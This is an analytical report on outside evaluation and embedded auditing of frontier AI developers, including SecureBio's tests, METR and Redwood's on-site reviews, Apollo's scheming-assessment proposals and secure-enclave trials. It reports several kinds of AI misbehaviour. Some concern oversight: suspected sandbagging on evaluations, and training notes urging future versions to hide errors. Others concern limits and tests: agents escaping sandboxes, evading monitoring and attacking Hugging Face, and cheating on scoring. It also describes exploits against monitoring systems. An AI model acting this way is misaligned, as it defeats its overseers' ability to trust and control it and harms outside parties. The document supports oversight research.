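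Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold in its safety policy, that of AI doubling the company's rate of progress. METR, in a separate review inside Anthropic, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research there by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. METR's estimate came before this change of position, but the timing alone doesn't show that the estimate caused the change.

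### A fault found and corrected

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a clearer example of a test that changed a model. The dates come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026):

- 26 October 2026: SecureBio gets access.
- 30 October: it delivers preliminary findings.
- 6 November: OpenAI sends updated versions that are candidates for launch.
- 13 November: SecureBio delivers its final report.
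- 17 November: OpenAI releases the model.
- 2 December: SecureBio publishes a summary.

SecureBio received versions with OpenAI's full safeguards, with the classifiers (the filters around the model) switched off, and with neither classifiers nor trained refusals. The versions shared the same underlying model, so differences in their answers came from the safeguards.

One of SecureBio's tests consists of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. An early version of a newer OpenAI model, tested without the classifiers, rarely refused them. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests in the same configuration, so the safeguard had weakened. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

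The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected as long as the classifiers worked. OpenAI repaired a backup safeguard, which matters if someone gets around the classifiers. A black-box test of the finished product would have missed the fault because the classifiers hid it. SecureBio found the fault because it could switch off one layer of safeguards at a time, had a suitable test ready and knew how the previous model had performed.

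It's less clear how thorough the repair was, because the evidence for it comes from the same test that exposed the problem. OpenAI might also have found the weakness on its own. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the company adjusted what both new models refuse after it saw them become easier to jailbreak. Still, SecureBio reported the fault 18 days before the release, early enough for OpenAI to act on it. If the finding had come on the eve of the launch, the company would have had to either delay or release with a known weakness.

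Outside testing has also delayed releases, although in the documented cases the pressure came from a government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on 9 July. The delay was caused by the need to run tests, not by any particular result. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their hacking abilities. No non-profit evaluator in the table had comparable power.

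### When evaluators disagree

Several organisations tested GPT-6.2 Astra and got different results. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own biology tests for its High threshold showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while those for the more serious Critical threshold showed a small improvement. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Two experts judged the model's ideas for biological threats weak overall. On hacking, UK AISI placed the model among the most capable models, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

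Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra, and he sees hints of sandbagging in the results from SecureBio and UK AISI. Differences between the evaluators' questions could also explain at least some of the pattern, since a model can improve in one area of biology or hacking and not in another.

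The hacking results from UK AISI and Irregular are compatible. UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra, without the guardrails of the public version, against a simulated network it had spent five months building. It had expected no model released in 2026 to break in. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours and at a cost of $168. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate is above 78% with 95% confidence. But GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, though more slowly and at greater cost. Because both models passed, the test can't show how far apart their abilities are. Engadget notes that UK AISI presented the scores as a minimum and thought the models could probably do more.

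If OpenAI had hired only Sequitur, or only Irregular, readers would have formed a different view of the same model. Agreement between evaluators who use different methods is therefore worth more than a single report, and disagreement is a reason to look for the cause. Customers can't compare findings if the developer chooses only one evaluator per subject.

### Why developers use outsiders, and why they limit them

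The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) gives the developers' own explanation and describes practices that the Forum's member companies use or have considered. Outsiders may confirm a company's work or apply their own methods, as METR, SecureBio, Irregular and UK AISI did in the cases above. They may also supply skills or extra staff that the company lacks. The Forum says the most common contribution of this kind is specialist knowledge, for example in biosecurity.

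The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments should complement internal safety work rather than replace it. It says developers should decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, based on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. A model far from any dangerous threshold may need only a targeted check of the company's own tests, while one near a threshold could also benefit from independent methods. This leaves a gap, because the company's own estimate of how close the model is determines how much outsiders may examine, and that estimate could be wrong.

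The Forum gives several reasons for limiting access:

- An assessor who sees training data, model weights or the details of a safeguard could leak them, so assessors should receive the minimum information they need and prove beforehand that they can protect it.
- Full repetition of a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Some tests depend on secret techniques or on infrastructure that the company can't safely share.
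- Few people combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.
- Without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

These constraints are real, although the companies that cite them also benefit from the limits on testing. Security might be a reason to withhold the weights from an evaluator, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator should get three working days instead of 20. Charnock and colleagues say more directly that longer tests tie up the developer's employees and can interfere with the release schedule. They argue that other industries have found ways to manage such burdens, and that the benefits of wider access may well outweigh them.

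The Forum has a reasonable argument for testing late. It says that outsiders learn most from a version that represents what customers will use, since results from an earlier one may reflect a passing stage of development. For example, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released. But a developer can arrange both early and late tests. OpenAI gave SecureBio an early version and later the candidates for launch, and the fault was discovered between the two.

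### Missing evidence

All ten releases in the table come from OpenAI and Anthropic. This reflects what companies disclose as well as what they do. The only entry for Google in miclchen's collection is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which "external testing groups" had for "a number of weeks" in 2024. The groups are unnamed, so nobody can ask them what they found, check their competence or find out whether they had other business with Google, and their reputations are not at stake as a named evaluator's would be.

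Public documents also rarely reveal whether someone softened or withheld a negative result, so readers can't tell how many findings are missing. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR says that OpenAI's review of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol changed none of its conclusions, but adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block those that depended on confidential information. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If developers withhold unfavorable results more often than favorable ones, the published reports make models look safer than the tests did.

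System cards have a related bias because developers write them for models they release. If an outside test persuaded a company to abandon a model or retrain it for months, there might be no card that records it. The successes of outside testing could therefore be harder to see than its failures. This bias is the opposite of the one that withheld findings create, and nobody has the figures to tell which is larger.

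The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the test. SecureBio's report comes closest to showing this, because the fault, the warning and the correction followed one another within days. Even then, OpenAI's own staff might have caught the weakness before launch. For most other releases, the record contains a test result and a release date but nothing to show whether one affected the other. Developers could make the evidence far more informative with little effort by writing down, before they hear from the outside testers, which faults they already know about and whether they intend to release the model. Comparing that note with the final decision would show what the testers had added.

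## Assessments carried out inside AI companies

The danger from internal deployment depends on what the models have permission to do, how well the company monitors them and whether staff act on the warnings. An outsider who receives only a copy of the model can't examine any of that. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, dates the first one to March 2026.

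### Reviews from outside the company

In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, a written argument about the danger that the company's models would secretly undermine its work. The review was at assurance level AAL-1, where a reviewer can find gaps in the reasoning but has to rely on the company for most of the evidence.

METR had access to internal models at four developers for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Apollo Research cites this report for the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. For example, they depend on whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model and how staff respond when a model does something worrying.

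METR's conclusions also depended on how far it could trust existing alignment assessments to reveal dangerous tendencies. According to a Redwood Research blog post, METR broadly agreed with the companies that these assessments were reliable, but was less certain. The post argues that the assessments are less reliable than developers claim. If so, METR's risk estimates could be too low, because a model that recognises alignment tests and behaves well in them would have misled METR as well as the developer.

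### Work on site in 2026

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this pilot revealed several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic's own staff had evidently missed some that an outsider could find in three weeks, though one person working on part of one system couldn't estimate how many more there were.

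The next embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI's models had got around the restrictions on their internet access and evaded the company's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR sent two people and another non-profit sent one. They had two days on site at first, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice.

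METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The counts are probably more reliable than the explanation of the motive, which the investigators had to infer from records of what the agents wrote and did. They could not run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so they couldn't change one detail of the situation and see whether the agents behaved differently, as researchers had done when they edited o3's reasoning.

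The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. Reading 70,000 items at one a minute would take almost 1,200 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours in total. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also acknowledged that no good methods existed for understanding what many agents are trying to do when they work together.

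Being close to OpenAI's staff still helped. The investigators could ask how OpenAI had built its datasets, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved too limited. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can also make such requests remotely, but working on site makes the exchange easier, especially when the information is sensitive.

During the same summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the review lasted from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

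The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also identified a possible way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this. By contrast, after SecureBio found a weakened safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra, it could repeat the same test on the repaired version.

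The tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses that the companies had missed. Two short exercises by three people can't show how common such weaknesses are across the industry, but they are a reason to doubt a developer's assurances about monitoring that no outsider has tested.

### Could testing the finished model have caught the attack?

Apollo Research correctly argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it took place during internal testing. Part of the failure also lay outside the model. The agents exploited a vulnerability in their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop them. An outside tester who uses a model through an API learns nothing about the developer's sandbox.

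However, outside tests of another finished model had given some warning. In June, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to learn about the secret tests used to score its work. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they were being scored on a test. METR's finding was a good reason to check the sandbox before giving such models a hacking test, but OpenAI could not have predicted from it that the sandbox would fail or whom the agents would attack. Apollo's claim therefore holds for the attack itself, although outside testing had already revealed the tendency behind it.

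Nobody can show that an embedded assessment would have prevented the break-in either. The review that began on 21 July found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, so a similar review in June might have led OpenAI to improve it in time. But a June review might have missed the flaw in the sandbox.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published a few days before the attack, makes a broader argument for following a model's training. A scheming model can escape detection in the final checkpoint only if it times its misbehavior well enough that none is visible while its developers can still control it, and if people understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other situations. A tendency to scheme might have been visible earlier in training, before the model learned to conceal it.

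Apollo proposes three kinds of examination, each of which would give outsiders different evidence:

- **Checkpoint tests:** evaluators test versions of the model saved during training, to see whether a worrying tendency appears and later drops out of sight.
- **Data inspections:** evaluators examine the examples, tasks and rewards used in training, to see whether the developer rewarded the model for behaving badly.
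- **Process reviews:** evaluators study the developer's record of what went wrong during training and what it changed in response.

Process reviews address a problem that developers may create unintentionally. Staff who notice alarming reasoning may train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it many times may teach the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable regardless of what it does next. The final checkpoint would then look reassuring, and reviewers would need the record of changes to see why that is weak evidence.

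There is some evidence that worrying behaviour develops during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and breaches of safety requirements from the user. OpenAI and Apollo Research also jointly found that models can increasingly put their grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

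Even so, Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training than afterwards. The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle this, because the agents left an extensive record of what they were doing. The incident is a strong argument for examining how a company monitors its agents, but much weaker evidence about a model that conceals its aims by the end of training. Apollo's proposal would also let evaluators work while training continues, so they wouldn't delay the release.

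### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that urged the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. Companies would need a way to verify that their rivals were slowing down too, so he proposed embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to them regardless of what others did. According to Krywko, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

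Verifying a slowdown would be much harder than anything METR had done on site. An evaluator would have to know about every large training run, including any that the company wanted to hide. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, that takes an AAL-3 audit. By December the companies had agreed to more limited work:

| Company | Assessor | Team and time | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | – | First embedded evaluator that Anthropic named |
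| Anthropic | METR | Six researchers, announced in October | Assess risks with employee-level access |
| OpenAI | METR | – | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitoring again |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
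| OpenAI | Goodfire | – | Analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's choice of the consulting company Accenture was controversial. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, although a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

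Security specialists disagreed about METR's work inside Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied, in effect, that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. Both have a point. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9 shows that a small team can answer an important question, but it isn't evidence that the parts of the company METR had no time to examine are in order.

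The four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can review selected tests and transcripts and use a few models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

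Access to staff is a particular weakness. Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it may suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Employees may still hesitate to talk because of two recent dismissals at OpenAI. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the two people blamed their dismissal on how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

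Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This is consistent with OpenAI's terms, which also cover intermediate checkpoints. But an employee doesn't need the company's permission for each conversation with a colleague. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He also points out that OpenAI's announcement left out the September promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI instead tied the work to the White House accord, in which it had agreed only to independent assessments of its safety controls.

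### GovAI's proposal

Charnock and colleagues published their proposal nine days after the pledges, before anyone had settled what employee-like access would mean. They recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas. In monitoring, evaluators would check whether the developer watches everything important that its agents do, whether harmful behaviour reliably triggers a warning, and whether someone follows up on the warning. In security, they would examine the limits on what agents can do and try to get around them. In alignment, they would test models throughout their life cycle and consider whether current training methods will still work on more capable models.

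They chose these areas because each is central to the risks of internal deployment, evaluators could start on them soon, and outsiders can't examine them properly without deep access. The table compares their main recommendations with the terms of OpenAI's pilots.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring, security controls and alignment, with more areas later | Mainly alignment and monitoring, with a separate task for each assessor |
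| Information | The same access as employees who do similar risk work; a stated reason for every refusal | Agreed models, data and staff |
| Duration | Continuous | Four months (Apollo); six weeks (Transluce) |
| Timing | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Periods agreed in advance |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months | Two reports (Apollo); one report, on released models only (Transluce) |
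| Escalation | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body; later, a government body | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee (Transluce) |

Continuous assessment lets an evaluator notice when staff give models new tools or permissions, and check whether an earlier repair still works. A single visit can miss later changes. The monitoring review at OpenAI, for example, covered the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic assessments, with further visits after incidents, until continuous assessment is possible.

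Escalation procedures set out who must respond when an evaluator finds something serious. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make a senior safety employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Concerns that are serious or stay unresolved should go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would then publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and report on its progress, so that readers could check how it responded.

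Transluce's agreement with OpenAI partly follows this design. Transluce can take disagreements about access and other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete findings. But the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a dangerous tendency in one of these models, it could warn the committee but not the public, and everyone it could formally turn to would belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

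Charnock and colleagues would bring in a government body only when other mechanisms have failed, and only once embedded assessments have matured. That seems too slow for internal deployment. The July attack harmed another company, Hugging Face, which would have had no role in an escalation procedure that ended with OpenAI's board.

Charnock and colleagues also consider why developers might refuse. Evaluators on site could overhear trade secrets, uncover something embarrassing or take up employees' time. They suggest separate workspaces, company devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that developers have to accept most of the risk of embarrassment, because assessments are meant to reveal problems. They also acknowledge that companies can avoid this exposure by not taking part if the system is voluntary.

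One of their suggestions, exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out, would undermine the rest. Such clauses might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but the company would have the strongest reason to withdraw when the findings were worst.

### Testing a developer's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this to subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a company can safely continue developing frontier models only if it can make four claims with confidence:

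1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. The company would detect reasoning that led to it.

Apollo will examine these claims at OpenAI in two stages. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI will provide checkpoints, training data and records of how it intervened in training. The pilot will therefore use all three kinds of evidence in Apollo's July proposal, but only for selected models.

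The result of an assessment is easier to interpret when evaluators state the claims they are testing. If they report only that they found nothing alarming, readers have to guess what they looked for. If they list the claims, they can report which ones the evidence supports, which it refutes and which they could not test. Apollo and OpenAI have agreed that Apollo may publish the limits of its assessments, including the questions it could not assess.

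Some of the claims are much harder to support than to refute. A single documented attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim. But if evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and find no attempt, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 attempts per million sessions.

Automated monitors can search far more sessions than people can read, but the search is only useful if the monitors can detect subversive reasoning, so the third claim depends on the fourth. The second claim also partly depends on the fourth, since a model that can hide its reasoning may also pass the tests. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor therefore makes the second, third and fourth claims harder to support.

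Evaluators who work from a list of claims may never look at a problem that the list leaves out. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. Before July, OpenAI would hardly have thought to claim that its agents could not organise an attack on a message board. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to have enough freedom to find such "unknown unknowns". An assessment could cover the developer's claims at a minimum and leave evaluators some time for questions they choose themselves. METR's freedom to set priorities within one training run is a limited version of this.

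### Evaluators who share an office

Some auditors object to evaluators working inside the company at all. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that embedded auditors would join the staff for Friday night drinks, come to see them almost as friends and find it difficult to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Cultural capture happens when outsiders gradually adopt a company's view of itself without being bribed or threatened.

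Chiodo says that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Von Arx likewise told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Contact with staff could compromise evaluators, but it is also one of their best sources of information. OpenAI's restrictions on conversations may keep assessors from getting too friendly with its staff, but they also let the company decide whose views the assessors hear.

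Some of the measures that Charnock and colleagues suggest for protecting trade secrets would also reduce the danger of capture. Evaluators with a separate workspace would spend less time socialising with the people whose work they assess. The proposed waiting period is less useful here, because it applies to jobs with the developer's competitors, and an evaluator who hopes for a job with the developer itself has more reason to be lenient. American law already imposes a one-year wait before certain senior bank examiners can take paid work from a bank they supervised.

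Publishing detailed methods and evidence would also help, because other researchers could then check whether a conclusion favorable to the developer follows from them. Remote evaluators face pressure too, because they depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model. Rotating team members, as bank regulators rotate resident examiners, would limit personal ties, but each new person would need time to learn how the company's systems work, and that familiarity is a large part of what makes embedded assessments useful.

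The assessments completed by the autumn of 2026 can't settle the argument about capture. METR and Redwood Research reported findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic and OpenAI, but their visits lasted about three weeks at most, which left little time for capture to develop. The risk is greater in the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend. A developer could reduce it by keeping a permanent team that knows its systems and having evaluators from elsewhere check the team's most important conclusions against the same evidence.

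## Trials of secure access and safe testing

Developers limit access partly because model weights, training data and details of safeguards can leak. An evaluator can also misuse access, for example by planning a cyberattack with a helpful-only version of the model.

Auditors also need to keep their private test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, even by accident, and that model's score will then be a poor measure of its ability. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the problem of protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy".

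### Access to the model, information and time

In their January 2026 paper on tests for dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator may receive: access to the model, information about it, and time. They use the first two to define three access levels. These levels describe what the evaluator receives, whereas the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

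| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box: prompts and answers, sometimes with raw reasoning, checkpoints or versions without safeguards | Grey-box: also output probabilities, some internal activity, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | White-box: all internal activity and gradients, any kind of fine-tuning, direct tests of the filters |
| Information | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and of topics excluded from training | Substantial, such as test methods, sample sizes and the filters' error rates | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data |
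| What it adds | Finds basic vulnerabilities | Better elicitation and more precise estimates | Can reveal abilities that prompts alone would miss |
| Main risk to the developer | Misuse of a version without safeguards | Clues to the model's architecture | Reconstruction of parts of the model, possibly even its weights |
| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

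Charnock and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, count seeing a model's raw reasoning as black-box access. By this definition, METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were black-box, although both evaluators could use versions without safeguards.

The three kinds of access affect one another. An evaluator with only one week can't make much use of hundreds of pages of internal reports. Access to output probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline because tests then need fewer samples. But one kind of access can't fully replace another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor may stay hidden from an evaluator who has the entire training dataset but can only prompt the model.

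### Interfaces, rooms and clean teams

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends prompts through an API built for testing, and the server returns the answer along with data such as reasoning traces and output probabilities. The evaluator may also upload examples and have the server fine-tune the model on them, without receiving a copy of the weights.

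Output probabilities make rare answers easier to find. Suppose that 2% of the time, a model gives a particular one-word answer that would reveal a dangerous ability. An evaluator who samples 50 answers has a 36% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read all the probabilities finds the 2% in a single query. The probabilities can also reveal trade secrets, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

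An API mainly protects the developer. The developer's servers receive every test question in readable form, so the evaluator has to trust the developer's promise not to store or train on them.

Some documents are too sensitive to send to an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including supervised reading rooms, escorts, background checks, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an auditor opens. OpenAI used escorts and company devices when METR and Redwood Research reviewed its monitoring system.

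Brundage and colleagues propose showing certain information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement, called a clean team, in which a few people study the other company's secrets and pass on only their conclusions. In an AI audit, a clean team might examine the records of a training run and tell the other auditors whether the records support the company's claim about the run's size. The other auditors would still have to take the finding on trust, but from colleagues rather than from the company.

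Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material that auditors are not allowed to read. The auditors would then need some assurance that the summary leaves out nothing important, which is harder to get if the company under audit built the model that writes the summary.

Supervised rooms work for occasional visits, but *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler procedures and technical infrastructure that can handle many audits. It presents software from OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology, as a way to provide this.

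### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. When an enclave starts, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that never leaves the hardware. It also computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software as it loads, and signs the result to produce a report called an attestation. Users send in their data only if the fingerprint matches that of software they trust.

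Trask and colleagues use an enclave for what they call a double-blind evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's secret:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the machine off but can't see inside it.
2. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock model or mock test for the other to work with.
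4. Each uploads its real model or test, together with its code.
5. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties have agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

The fifth step creates a problem because the code may itself contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave. Even without knowing what the hidden code does, the evaluator can therefore be fairly sure that it won't leak the test questions.

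The protection would fail if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer worked together to break it, if someone extracted a chip's secrets, or if the software inside the enclave had a serious flaw.

### From a toy model to Gemini

OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's confidential tests, so neither organisation risked a real secret. Preparing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that, about 4%. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

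In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first trials to use a company's real model and real private tests (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

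The trial protected Google's secrets better than the evaluators'. Google built the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. Its engineers decided that rewriting the model's code with only open-source components would be too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code, a limit it knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Google's attestation service requires more trust in the company. A dishonest developer in Google's position would have had more opportunities to read the prompts than the general method allows. The prompts were still much safer than they would have been with an API that delivers them in readable form.

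Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured the slowdown for seven models on one machine with eight newer chips. It did not measure transfers between machines, which it describes as structurally harder to protect. In a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips might also reveal something about the model.

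The need for approval also makes the method better suited to a fixed list of questions, which may need only one round of approval, than to elicitation, which involves changing prompts and tools many times. Both parties might have to review each change to the code. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

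### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

The version an evaluator tests may differ from the one customers get, and with an ordinary API the evaluator can't be sure which model is answering.

Attestation could settle the question. During the test, the enclave would record the fingerprint of the model's weights and software. After release, the developer's public servers would produce a signed report of their own, and the evaluator would compare the two. Trask and colleagues describe three features that make an attestation trustworthy:

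- Each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, so the fingerprint covers the whole system.
- Anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same fingerprint, so users know what the fingerprint stands for.
- The user includes a new random number in each request for a report, which prevents the developer from sending an old one.

Only the lowest layers, which come from the chip manufacturer, remain closed to inspection. They are the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter them to target one evaluator.

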